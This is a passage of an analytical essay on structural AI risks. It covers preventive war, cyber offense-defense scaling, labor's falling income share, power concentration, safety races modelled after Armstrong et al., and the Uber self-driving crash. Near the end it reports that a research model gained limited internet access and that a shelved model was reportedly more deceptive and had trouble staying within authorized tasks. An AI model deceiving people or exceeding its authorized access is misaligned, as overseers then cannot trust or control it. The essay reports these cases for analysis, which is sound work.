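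Dafoe is also concerned about wars that begin because one state expects to become weaker. Suppose a state has a 50 percent chance of winning a war today but expects its chance to be 20 percent in ten years, because its rival is ahead in AI. The rival may promise to be generous later, but nothing would force it to keep that promise, so the declining state might fight now. Unlike the strike in the earlier example, this kind of war, called a preventive war, does not require fear of an imminent attack.

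Expectations about AI could be enough on their own to destabilize rivalry between states. In *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) noted that the US National Security Strategy already listed AI among a small number of technologies critical to the country's future. A rival could worry about how the United States will act on that judgment without knowing whether it is correct.

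### The cybersecurity dilemma

In international relations, a security dilemma arises when the steps one state takes to protect itself make others feel less safe. The cybersecurity dilemma is the same problem in computer networks. A state that breaks into a rival's network for early warning also gains access it could later use for sabotage, so the rival has a reason to break in too.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe write that many analysts worry AI will help attackers in cyberspace more than defenders. States would then be under more pressure to get into each other's networks ahead of time and to escalate quickly in a crisis. Horowitz and colleagues write that autonomous cyber tools might accidentally enter a sensitive military network, and that the country that found the intrusion could mistake it for the start of an attack on its nuclear command.

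### How the balance changes as investment grows

*How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) shows that as both sides become more capable, the balance can tip toward attackers and then back again. Arguments that AI favors attackers often assume that such growth either leaves the balance unchanged or tips it one way. One of the paper's models concerns zero days, software flaws that the developers and users do not know about.

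Suppose a system has *N* flaws. The attacker puts in effort *A* and the defender puts in effort *D*, and each unit of effort finds one flaw on average. The two sides search at random and independently. The attacker finds min(*N*, *A*) flaws, but it can use only those the defender has missed. The expected number of usable flaws is therefore

E[*S*] = min(*N*, *A*) × (*N* − min(*N*, *D*)) / *N*.

If there are ten flaws and both sides put in equal effort, the results are as follows:

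| Flaws each side finds | Flaws the attacker can expect to use |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0 |

At first, when attacker and defender both put more effort into finding flaws, the attacker benefits, because the two seldom find the same ones. Once each side finds more than half of the flaws, further effort helps the defender. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling and find the same pattern in a model of ground invasions, where an attacker can concentrate on a gap along the border until the defender has enough troops to leave none.

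The pattern depends on the defender being able to cover everything, which is probably not possible in missile defense. If a ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile and each interceptor has a 90 percent chance of success, one missile in an attack of 10 gets through on average. In an attack of 100, ten get through, even though the ship fires ten times as many interceptors. Garfinkel and Dafoe think drone swarms might be easier to stop, because defending drones can hover around a target and coordinate with one another, but they are far from certain of this.

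In 2019, human testers still found flaws that automated tools missed, and Garfinkel and Dafoe considered the short-term effect of automation unclear. AI has since become much better at finding flaws, which in their model moves both sides down the table. This makes the early fear about cyberattacks more justified if defenders are still in the upper rows and less justified if they have reached the lower ones. If both sides use similar tools, they will tend to find the same flaws, which favors the defender.

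However, in the model, a flaw becomes harmless once the defender finds it, while in practice someone has to write a patch and everyone has to install it. The model also leaves out the new flaws that new software brings. Rivalry between states adds another difficulty, because governments stockpile zero days to use against other countries. An agency that finds a flaw and keeps it secret adds to the attackers' total, even if its own country runs the same software.

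Garfinkel and Dafoe decline to say whether a shift toward offense would cause more wars, because scholars disagree. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defense has a large advantage, since they can keep the peace with few weapons. They do worst when offense has a moderate advantage, because they have to arm heavily to deter attacks and any war is large. When offense has a large advantage, war is likely but tends to be smaller, quicker and less destructive. This weakens the assumption that every step toward offense makes states worse off, at least for conventional war. The result is much less reassuring for nuclear weapons, since even a short nuclear war could kill millions.

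## Labor displacement, concentrated markets and the power of citizens

AI could also do lasting harm in countries that never go to war. In two chapters of his agenda, Dafoe considers how employers might replace workers with machines, how a few firms and countries might capture most of the profits, and how rulers might come to need less cooperation from the people they govern. He gives each a few paragraphs, mostly research questions. He adds that the domestic questions matter less if AGI arrives within ten years, presumably because such changes take time.

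### From wages to capital

A country's income goes partly to labor, as wages and benefits, and partly to capital, as profits, interest and rent. If software can do a bookkeeper's work for $20,000 a year, an employer has little reason to pay a person $50,000 for it, so the bookkeeper accepts less or loses the job.

Cheaper machines reduce labor's share of all income only if firms replace people readily enough. Suppose machine work becomes 10 percent cheaper relative to wages. If firms respond by using 20 percent more of it relative to labor, they spend relatively more on machines, and labor's share falls. If they use only 5 percent more, they spend relatively less on machines, and labor's share rises. Economists call this responsiveness the elasticity of substitution, and labor's share falls when the elasticity is above one.

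Dafoe expects AI to reduce labor's share of income. He writes that AI will displace middle-class jobs, that on current trends the replacement jobs pay less, and that labor's share should keep shrinking once machines reach human level. He also points out that capital ownership is much more unequal than wages, so a shift of income from labor to capital increases inequality.

An illustration with invented numbers shows the size of the effect. Suppose the top tenth of the population receives 30 percent of labor income and 70 percent of capital income. If labor's share falls from 60 to 40 percent, the top tenth's share of all income changes as follows:

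- before: 0.60 × 30% + 0.40 × 70% = 46%
- after: 0.40 × 30% + 0.60 × 70% = 54%

Everyone else's share falls from 54 to 46 percent. They would still be richer on average if AI made the economy grow by more than about 17 percent. The calculation also assumes that nobody new acquires capital. If pension funds or governments bought large stakes in AI companies, the gains would spread further.

### How a few firms and countries pull ahead

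Software costs a lot to create and very little to copy. If a model costs $1 billion to train, a firm with a million customers has to recover $1,000 from each, while a firm with 100 million has to recover only $10. The larger firm can charge less, and its customers supply data that may improve the product and attract more customers. Dafoe mentions Google, Facebook and Amazon as firms with effectively no rivals in their main markets. He expects more markets to become similarly concentrated, because AI greatly increases the range of products that firms can supply digitally.

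These "superstar firms" can reduce labor's share even if they replace no workers. Suppose one firm pays 70 percent of its income to workers and a more automated rival pays 40 percent. If the two have equal incomes, labor's share across both is 55 percent. If the automated firm grows to four-fifths of their combined income, labor's share drops to 46 percent, even though neither firm has changed the percentage it pays workers. Dafoe thought the growth of superstar firms was plausibly already driving the decline in labor's share. If so, retraining workers would do little to stop the decline.

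In a 2022 handbook chapter, Dafoe gave more attention to forces that work against concentration. Rivals can learn much just from knowing that something is possible, employees can leave with business secrets, and competition often makes digital services very cheap. A billionaire uses largely the same navigation apps and video games as someone on a median wage. Dafoe thought it plausible that free services were worth tens of thousands of dollars a year to a smartphone user, so consumption could stay more equal than income, though free services do not give people a say in how a company or a country is run.

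According to Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026), Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, said in a November 2026 speech that competition could make AI "a cheap and ubiquitous commodity", while concentration would send the gains to the owners of a handful of companies. IANS's *US: Fed's Barr warns AI could widen wealth gap* (2026) reports that competition among AI companies has so far kept access relatively broad. Competition therefore helps protect against this risk, although it is the source of most of the other structural risks.

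The same economics may favor a few countries, since skilled people and new firms tend to gather in places like Silicon Valley. In 2018, governments without an AI industry worried about missing the most profitable part of the business. Dafoe thought this could lead to "AI nationalism", in which states spend heavily to keep AI capabilities at home and support their national champions.

He also asked whether governments would compete for AI companies by lowering taxes. If two countries each host firms with profits of $100 billion and tax them at 30 percent, each collects $30 billion. If one country then cuts its rate to 20 percent and attracts $80 billion of the other's profits, it collects $36 billion and the other collects $6 billion. The other country does better by matching the cut, and if the profits then divide evenly again, each collects $20 billion. Although both governments have acted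 sensibly, each has lost a third of its revenue from these firms at a time when more people may need support.

The result depends on how easily profits move. If only $10 billion had moved, the country that cut its rate would have collected $22 billion and would have done better to keep its old rate. Dafoe does not say which case is more realistic. He associates the danger with "slow scenarios", in which other forms of transformative AI are many decades away, and he expects security to outweigh economic considerations once AI brings a strategic military advantage.

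### Why a ruler might need fewer people

Workers and liberal institutions have done well over the past two centuries. Dafoe argued in 2022 that this may be because new technologies depended on them, both in the economy and in war. A government that relies on millions of employees to pay taxes and fight its wars has reason to keep them fairly content. That reason weakens as machines do more of the work and the fighting.

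In the agenda, Dafoe describes several tools that could strengthen a government against its own citizens. Search queries, emails, location data and face recognition could reveal what people do and perhaps what they intend. Software could map who knows whom, which would help the state find the organizers of an opposition group and disrupt it. Persuasive messages could draw away some of the group's supporters, and autonomous weapons could threaten the rest.

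Soldiers and police can refuse to carry out repression. During the attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991, members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days. Refusal can spread, since a soldier who sees others disobey has less to fear from joining them. A ruler with autonomous weapons would need the loyalty of only the few people who commanded and maintained them. Dafoe compares such weapons with the telegraph and radio, which let governments direct ambassadors and ship captains who had previously acted on their own judgment.

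Better engineering increases the danger that a ruler will use weapons against citizens, because a ruler would hesitate to depend on unreliable ones. Designers could program the weapons to reject unlawful orders, but somebody would still have to decide which orders were unlawful, and a ruler with that aim would want to make the decision.

### Tools that could strengthen citizens

AI could also help citizens against the state or elites. Dafoe imagines personal advisers that would let people take part in politics with better information and less effort. Translation software could help groups cooperate across languages, and filters could help readers avoid unreliable news and find counterarguments.

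Other tools could help people act together. In American elections, voters often abandon a third-party candidate they like because they expect everyone else to do so. Dafoe suggests that a voter could instead promise to support the candidate if 40 percent of the rest of the electorate agreed to do the same. Software could collect these promises and announce when there were enough. It could also search social media for people who hold a political position that no party represents and bring them together, though the same search would be just as useful to a secret police force.

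Surveillance can also help citizens by making officials more accountable. Cryptographic methods could let investigators search data for signs of crime without reading the data itself, so people would give up less privacy in return for security.

Dafoe expected capable personal advisers to arrive only when AI was close to AGI. That would give governments a head start, because much of the surveillance he describes needs only narrower systems. General-purpose assistants have since spread quickly. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) reported in the second *International AI Safety Report* that at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week. But Dafoe had in mind assistants aligned with their users, and an assistant owned by a large company may have to serve the company's interests, or those of a government that can pressure the company.

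In 2022, Dafoe still thought it was too early to say with confidence whether AI would strengthen or weaken the state overall. Printing and modern encryption had both taken some control away from central authorities.

### Forecasts and votes before 2018

The studies that Dafoe cited in 2018 mostly dealt with what machines might do in the future, or with older kinds of automation. Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz (2017) used economic theory to argue that AI could make everyone better off if governments taxed the winners and compensated the losers, and that many workers could otherwise end up poorer.

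Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne estimated that 47 percent of US employment was in occupations at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. They and a group of machine-learning researchers judged 70 occupations by hand, and a statistical model extended those judgments to about 700. In a 2018 study for the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, Ljubica Nedelkoska and Glenda Quintini used surveys of the tasks that individual workers did and found that 14 percent of jobs in 32 countries were highly automatable. Much of the gap arises because people with the same job title often do different work. Neither figure is a forecast of unemployment, since an employer may keep a person in a job that a machine could do.

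Automation may already have been affecting politics, and Dafoe summarizes three studies of this:

- Stefan Thewissen and David Rueda found more support for redistribution among people in more automatable jobs, using surveys from 17 European countries between 2002 and 2012.
- Massimo Anelli, Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig found that people more exposed to automation in 15 European democracies gave more support to nationalist and radical-right parties.
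- Frey, Chinchih Chen and Thor Berger found more support for Donald Trump in 2016 in US electoral districts that were more exposed to automation.

Correlations like these are hard to interpret because automation often affects the same places as foreign competition. But they suggest that people who feel threatened by machines vote in response, though not always for the same remedy. Reuters reported that a backlash against the rapid expansion of AI also helped swing the US midterm elections of November 2026. Displaced workers can therefore have considerable influence while elections still decide who governs, even if the 2025 argument that they will eventually lose that influence is right.

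### Jobs and income in 2026

Labor's share of income in the United States has fallen to record lows. Phillips (2026), in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, reports that the share for businesses outside farming fell from 66.2 percent in late 1960 to 53.7 percent in the first quarter of 2026. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported a further fall to 52.8 percent in *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. With the invented ownership figures used earlier, a fall as large as the one since 1960 would add about five percentage points to the top tenth's share of income.

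The Commerce Department's separate measure of workers' share of income, which covers the whole economy but leaves out what the self-employed earn, fell to 49.6 percent in the third quarter. This puts 2026 on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers receive less than half of the country's income, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) reports that corporate profits reached a record share at the same time.

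Dafoe was right about the direction, but AI probably explains little of the fall in workers' share of income so far. Most of the fall happened before 2010, and the Bureau's measure has mostly been between 54 and 57 percent since then. *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026) also reports economist Gregory Daco's view that the recent surprising gains in US productivity predate AI.

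*Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) reviews studies that disagree about AI's effect on employment. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues found in payroll records that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 16 percent, relative to other workers, after the release of ChatGPT. Chandar found no systematic difference between more and less exposed occupations in a large government survey. Both results could be correct, because workers in their early twenties are a small part of the labor force. General economic conditions may also account for some of the losses in exposed jobs.

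Wages might fall before employment does, as when a bookkeeper accepts less pay. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) reports that pay grew more slowly in occupations more exposed to AI, while employment growth had no significant relation to exposure. But pay in those occupations was already growing more slowly between 2015 and 2019, before generative AI. This is probably partly because exposed occupations tend to be well paid, and a given raise in dollars is a smaller percentage of a high wage.

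Barr said there had been "relatively little displacement" so far, though there were signs that AI was replacing workers in some sectors, especially younger and less experienced workers. He thought larger dislocations were possible if the labor market changed too fast for people to adjust. This seems a fair reading of the evidence. The long decline in labor's share of income makes the distribution of AI's gains more important, but it is not evidence that AI has already displaced workers on a large scale.

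### A 23 percent chance of rule by a few

Employment figures are a poor guide to how likely a small group is to take power. In *Paths to extreme power concentration* (2026), Stefan Torges of Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future at about 23 percent. By control he means that they can choose the long-run direction of civilization and nobody can remove them. His definition includes a group that sets the goals of the AI systems that run everything and then steps back.

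He assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that researchers solve the alignment problem in time. The 23 percent therefore applies only if AI systems can be controlled, and excludes the risk that AI itself takes over.

Torges considers the leaders of the most advanced autocracy, the most advanced democracy and the leading AI companies. He lists ways they could take control, alone or in coalitions, and gives each a range of probabilities. The ranges come from his intuition and from a simple quantitative model whose inputs are also intuitive estimates. He then adds up the midpoints. For example, he gives 2 to 10 percent to the route in which an autocracy overtakes the democracies in AI, so it adds 6 points to the total.

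That is one of his two largest routes. The other is an alliance between a democratic head of government and a leading AI company. Routes that involve only company leaders add up to only about 8 percent, mainly because the company's home government could notice the threat and intervene.

The total depends heavily on one assumption. Almost every route requires a single country to gain enough of an advantage to dominate all the others, and Torges puts the chance of this at about 70 percent. If it were 35 percent, the total would fall by almost half. Torges is open about this and about how wide his ranges are. His estimate is one informed person's opinion, useful mainly because he sets out its parts clearly enough for others to dispute them.

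For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed a much larger group of 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025, showing them one another's answers and reasons along the way. On average, the experts gave "power centralization" and "inequality & unemployment" each more than a 10 percent chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years, even with pragmatic measures to reduce the risk.

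This does not directly support Torges, because the experts were answering a different question. Their scale counted a financial loss of more than $100 billion as catastrophic. US income exceeds $30 trillion a year, so a shift of one percentage point from labor to capital would cost workers more than $300 billion. An expert could expect a loss the scale counts as catastrophic without expecting anything like a dictatorship.

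### Whether a power grab is misuse

Torges counts only deliberate seizures of power, not cases in which power becomes concentrated without anyone seizing it, so each of his routes is misuse in the ordinary sense. The result of Zwetsloot and Dafoe's one-agent test is less clear. If the leader of the most advanced autocracy gave up any wish to dominate the world, Torges's total of 23 percent would lose the 6 points for overtaking the democracies, and perhaps a few more for coalitions the leader might have joined, but most of it would remain.

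It makes more sense to classify the seizure of power separately from the conditions that allow it. A president who orders drones to arrest the opposition is misusing AI. But the officials who replaced soldiers with drones and clerks with software may only have wanted to save money or keep up with a rival army. By the time somebody wants to seize power, the people who might have refused to help have already been replaced, and the loss of that check is structural.

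Power could also become concentrated without anyone seizing it. Rose Hadshar, another researcher at Forethought, described such a future in an interview for the career advice organization 80,000 Hours. Elections continue, and the candidate who offers the best material benefits wins, but a small group of oligarchs decides foreign policy and investment and shapes what people believe. If the oligarchs had gained this power through ordinary business success, it would be a much clearer case of structural risk, because replacing any one of them would change little. The arrangement might also meet little resistance, since people in Hadshar's scenario are happy to go along with it because they are getting rich. As the earlier arithmetic shows, their incomes can rise while their share of the total falls.

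## How competition leads developers to take risks with safety

Safety measures probably take time and resources that a racing developer would rather devote to speed, so Dafoe expected races to make misaligned AI more dangerous. He cited a mathematical model of such a race that the Future of Humanity Institute had published five years earlier.

### A race that rewards carelessness

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team receives a random capability *c* between 0 and µ, then chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, builds its AI first, so taking precautions lowers a team's chance of winning.

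After that, only the winner's caution matters. Its AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Take two laboratories with *e* = 1 and µ = 1, neither of which knows how capable either of them is. Both start with a safety level of 0.90, and one considers lowering its level to 0.89:

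- Its chance of winning rises from 50 to about 51 percent. Winning is worth about 0.9 to it and losing is worth nothing, so it gains about 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009.
- If it wins, a disaster is now one percentage point more likely. It would have won half the time anyway, so it loses about 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005.

The gain is larger than the loss, so the laboratory lowers its safety, and the other does the same. They stop at a safety level of 0.50, where the gain from another small cut would equal the loss. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither laboratory can do better by changing only its own choice. Each still wins half the time, but the chance of disaster has risen from 10 to 50 percent, and each laboratory's expected value from the race has fallen from 0.45 to 0.25.

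When no team knows any capabilities, each chooses a safety level of *s* = µ/(*en*), or complete safety if that number is 1 or more. More teams make the race more dangerous because cutting safety still improves a team's chance of winning by the same amount, but the team wins less often and so suffers less often from its own carelessness. With five teams, each chooses a safety level of 0.2.

Armstrong and colleagues also consider teams that know their own capabilities, and teams that know everyone's. With µ = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

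| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capabilities | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

The race is more dangerous when teams know their own or each other's capabilities, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. A team that knows it is weak knows it can win only by taking risks with safety. If everyone's capabilities are public, the leader knows how close the second team is and takes only as much care as its lead allows. At *e* = 1, a leader ahead by 0.3 chooses a safety level of 0.3, which means a 70 percent chance of disaster.

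Adding teams can make the race safer if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than caution. In that case, only weak teams take risks with safety, and a weak team seldom wins against many others.

To apply Zwetsloot and Dafoe's one-agent test under the same assumptions, suppose that one of two laboratories with *e* = 1 publicly commits itself to complete safety. The other laboratory's best safety level then rises from 0.5 to about 0.82, and the chance of disaster falls from 50 to about 12 percent. If one of five laboratories makes the same commitment, the other four still compete with one another, and the chance falls only from 80 to about 75 percent. By this test, a crowded race is a much better example of structural risk than a race between two.

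These percentages are not forecasts, because the model has a single finish line and no customers, courts or regulators, and each team chooses its level of safety only once. The highest figures also depend on *e* = 1. A laboratory director who expects to die in a disaster would presumably much prefer a competitor's success, which implies an *e* well below 1, but a government that expects a rival to use AI to conquer it might be closer to 1.

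### What safety costs

How far developers cut back on safety depends partly on what it takes to achieve it. Dafoe asks governance researchers to estimate a "safety production function", which would show how much safety a developer gets from inputs such as money, computing power, talent and time for evaluation. A developer can also improve safety by limiting how fast, general or capable a system is, or by making it easier for staff to report risks.

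He divides opinions about the difficulty of the problem by how much reliable safety would add to the cost of development:

- Easy: about 1 to 10 percent.
- Medium: perhaps 10 to 100 percent.
- Hard or nearly impossible: more than 100 percent, possibly much more. People with this view compare the task to a moon landing without a single test launch.

Some people, he adds, simply say that nobody knows.

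If safety measures mainly add time, a 20-month project would take one extra month at 5 percent, ten at 50 percent and thirty at 150 percent. A developer three months ahead of its nearest rival could accept the one-month delay and still win.

People who agree that making AI safe is moderately difficult can still disagree about what will happen. Some think companies already have strong incentives to build safe systems, as they do with bridges. Others expect those incentives to improve after a few accidents lead to lawsuits, regulation and consumer pressure, or expect people to muddle through as they have with nuclear weapons. Pessimists think profit, power and overconfidence will make developers too impatient to ensure safety. Dafoe points out that learning from accidents works only if recoverable accidents come before any unrecoverable ones.

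The safety–performance trade-off is how much performance or speed a developer gives up for more safety. Dafoe expected governance to be hardest if this trade-off is steep and small advantages in performance bring large economic or political rewards, especially advantages over rivals. In the model, a low µ makes the trade-off steep, because giving up a little safety improves a team's position a lot. High enmity (*e*) makes coming second worse for a team. Two teams with µ = 0.5 and *e* = 1 face a 75 percent chance of disaster if neither knows its own capability or the other's. If µ rises to 2, or *e* falls to 0.25, both teams choose complete safety. A steep trade-off or high enmity can therefore be manageable if the other is low enough. When both are bad, ordinary incentives are least likely to be enough, and Dafoe thought more extreme solutions might be necessary.

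Better technical methods would reduce this kind of structural risk, because competition causes harm here by making systems less controllable, and the resulting disaster is an accident. If researchers halved the number of points a team gives up for each unit of safety, the chance of disaster would fall from 50 percent to zero in the example with two teams, and from 80 to 60 percent with five. The same research would do little about competition among systems that remain controllable.

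In 2018, nobody had measured the trade-off for advanced AI, and theory was also limited. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) points to a long literature on how competition and externalities encourage risk-taking, but finds too little work on when the effect is severe, including the role of steep trade-offs in races between states.

### The Uber crash

On the night of March 18, 2018, a self-driving Volvo that Uber was testing struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Zwetsloot and Dafoe argue that this explanation is incomplete. By their account, the car detected Herzberg soon enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had purposely turned the brake off. The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad compared with competitors'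 cars. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly considering cutting the self-driving unit because of its poor market prospects. Zwetsloot and Dafoe conclude that more and better engineers might have helped, but that the pressures on them also had to change.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, finished its work nine months after their article appeared. Its final report, NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), includes a detailed timeline:

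- 5.6 seconds before impact, the radar detected Herzberg, and the software classified her as a vehicle.
- Over the next four seconds, the software switched between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other". Each time it changed its classification, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not work out that she was crossing the road.
- 1.2 seconds before impact, the software recognized that a collision was imminent. Avoiding it would have required harder braking than Uber allowed, and the software suppressed braking for one second.
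- 0.2 seconds before impact, the car sounded an alarm for the operator and began a plan to slow down gradually. It hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

The vision system contributed more to the crash than Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought. It detected an object early but never classified it as a pedestrian, and Uber had not designed the software to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

Uber told the NTSB that it suppressed its own system's emergency braking because false alarms could cause extreme and unnecessary maneuvers. It also disabled Volvo's factory-installed emergency brake whenever Uber's software was driving. The companies said that the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and might interfere with each other, and that the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. In simulations that assumed perfect sensors, Volvo found that its system would have avoided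 hitting Herzberg in 17 of 20 variations and slowed the car to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. Zwetsloot and Dafoe were therefore probably right that an emergency brake could have saved her, though the brake in these simulations was Volvo's rather than Uber's. Uber and Volvo solved both compatibility problems after the crash, before tests resumed that December.

The evidence that competition was the motive comes mainly from Business Insider, which interviewed seven current and former employees later in 2018 and saw internal documents. Managers were planning a demonstration ride for the chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi. For a separate year-end demonstration, a member of the product team asked engineers in November 2017 to allow no more than one "bad experience" per ride. Two days later, several engineers announced by email that they were turning off the car's ability to brake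 or swerve hard on its own. They said this was for safety, because sudden maneuvers could endanger other drivers if the operator did not take over. Employees also described bonuses for reaching milestones quickly. The whole industry had treated miles driven without human help as a measure of progress, which could discourage operators from taking control.

The timing suggests a competitive motive, and the engineers could have had both motives, since a car that brakes for shadows endangers the driver behind it and looks bad in a demonstration. But Zwetsloot and Dafoe state the competitive motive as fact, even though the engineers gave a different one in their own email.

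In its statement of probable cause, the NTSB blames the operator, who was looking at her phone, and lists Uber's inadequate safety culture as a contributing factor. It does not mention competition. Uber's self-driving unit had no safety division and no formal safety plan. In the fall of 2017 it had gone from two operators per car to one, partly so that it could run more cars. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Herzberg might therefore have survived if the operator had been watching the road, but other operators doing the same job in the same kind of car could still have become distracted.

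Taking risks with safety did not help Uber catch up, either. The company stopped road tests the day after the crash, and Arizona's governor had the state suspend Uber's permission to test there. Uber also settled a lawsuit with Herzberg's family. When tests resumed, Uber limited them to a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 miles per hour.

### When safety pays

Uber's losses came from the kinds of incentives that normally make companies careful. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) examine when market forces, liability law and regulation are enough to make them careful. All three researchers worked at OpenAI. They use Zwetsloot and Dafoe's term "structural risks" for harms such as joblessness and military conflict.

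A market rewards safety if companies know how safe their products are, customers can find out too, and customers care enough to pay for it. A company with a dangerous product then loses sales and reputation. Liability law and regulation can make up for some of the market's failures by making companies pay for harm, inform their customers or meet a minimum standard.

Askell and colleagues think these incentives are probably weaker for AI than for most other products. Airline passengers cannot evaluate aviation software, and buyers of complex machine-learning systems have similar trouble evaluating what they buy. Even experts struggle to explain why a neural network made a particular decision.

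The market also does little to protect people like Herzberg, who never bought the product. Suppose a test costs a company $10 million and prevents $4 million of expected harm to customers and $20 million to others. The test is worth $14 million more than it costs, but a company that pays only for harm to its customers will skip it. If the company were liable for all the harm, it would run the test. Liability is less effective against catastrophes, since a company cannot pay more than it owns, and there may be no survivors to sue.

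Competition weakens the incentives for safety further if being first is valuable. The first company in a market may be able to patent its inventions, hire scarce researchers and make it hard for customers to leave. But Askell and colleagues acknowledge that latecomers often do better, because they can learn from the leader's research and mistakes and know more about the market and its rules when they enter. If the advantage of being first is weak, companies have little reason to race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues therefore say that their analysis covers more pessimistic scenarios, in which the first company has at least a moderate advantage.

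They also doubt that AI development has a finish line like the one Armstrong and colleagues imagined. Companies may instead keep racing to stay ahead. The pressure to trade safety for speed would then be greatest while the gaps between companies are small, and weaker for a company far in front.

Askell and colleagues think many companies would prefer to be more careful if others were too, which makes responsible development partly a problem of cooperation. They often write as if companies cared only about profit. They don't believe this, but assume it to analyze a kind of worst case, and they warn that treating companies this way can be self-fulfilling.

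### Militaries that fear falling behind

Armed forces don't face the same checks as companies. Foreign civilians can't pressure a rival army to make its missiles safer by refusing to buy them, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe note that no legitimate authority stands above governments to impose safety rules on them.

The United States pursues technological superiority partly to deter attacks. In CNAS's *Technology Roulette* (2018), former US Navy secretary Richard Danzig argues that deterrence does not prevent accidents and that pursuing superiority makes them more likely. New military systems are complex and hard to understand, and they interact with one another. Other countries soon copy them, often with lower safety standards and smaller safety budgets. Danzig expects the American national security establishment to lose control of what it creates a number of times, and says nobody can reliably estimate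 the risk.

Danzig also doubts that keeping a person "in the loop", with the final decision to fire, gives much protection. Breaking Defense's *Why A ‘Human In The Loop’ Can’t Control AI* (2018), which draws on an interview with him, explains that most commanders now see a battle through screens. If software misidentifies construction workers carrying pipes as insurgents with rocket launchers, the person giving the order may see only insurgents. If it attributes a North Korean cyberattack to Russia, a president would be deciding whether to retaliate against the wrong country.

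Testing is also less helpful in war, because an army can't rehearse an enemy's surprises the way a company can test its cars on the roads where customers will drive them. After the first of the two accidental Patriot shootdowns in 2003, the Army ordered crews to take the system off automatic mode. One unit misunderstood an order and switched automatic mode back on, and the second shootdown killed a US Navy pilot.

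Danzig's examples are better evidence that complicated weapons cause accidents than that competition causes them. The Patriot errors came from poor software and confused orders, and an army with no rivals in AI could have made them. In his argument, competition matters mainly because it leads armies to adopt such weapons before they understand them.

Belief in a race might be enough to cause this haste. An article in Foreign Affairs (2019) argues that the real danger to each country is that the perception of a race will lead everyone to deploy unsafe systems. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) argues that military spending on AI was far too small to count as an arms race. That weakens the case for hurrying but doesn't remove the danger, because officials can skip tests just as easily on a small budget.

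*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that, by invoking a supposed arms race and speculative existential risks, AI companies and organizations that work on AI safety have replaced established safety methods with vague ones and made it easier for the military to adopt AI under lower standards. It expects a race to the bottom in the use of general-purpose AI models for national security, and if it is right, people who warn about races may be helping to cause them.

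### Haste and restraint in 2026

The leading AI laboratories now compete much more closely than they did in 2018. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, reported in November 2026 that Google had sped up its releases again, with four models in seven weeks. Frequent releases do not prove that a company skipped tests, since each model may differ only slightly from the last. Complaints from safety staff are more direct evidence. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had resigned by early October and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary.

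OpenAI slowed down several times that year. Axios reported in August that the company was pausing some of its training for two weeks. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a second pause, from September 20 to October 1, which stopped all training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, and cited a Wall Street Journal account that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorized tasks.

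These decisions are evidence against the strongest version of the race argument, in which no developer can wait while its rivals continue. They fit the account by Askell and colleagues better. Business customers have good reason to avoid software that exceeds its instructions, so OpenAI may have protected its sales as well as the public by holding the model back. Customers would find deception harder to notice, so a company would have less commercial reason to delay a release over it.

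OpenAI also gave up fairly little by pausing. The two pauses together lasted less than a month, and it released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Its conduct in 2026 is weak evidence of what it would do if making a model safe took an extra year and a rival were a few weeks behind.

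## Why the proposed remedies were collective

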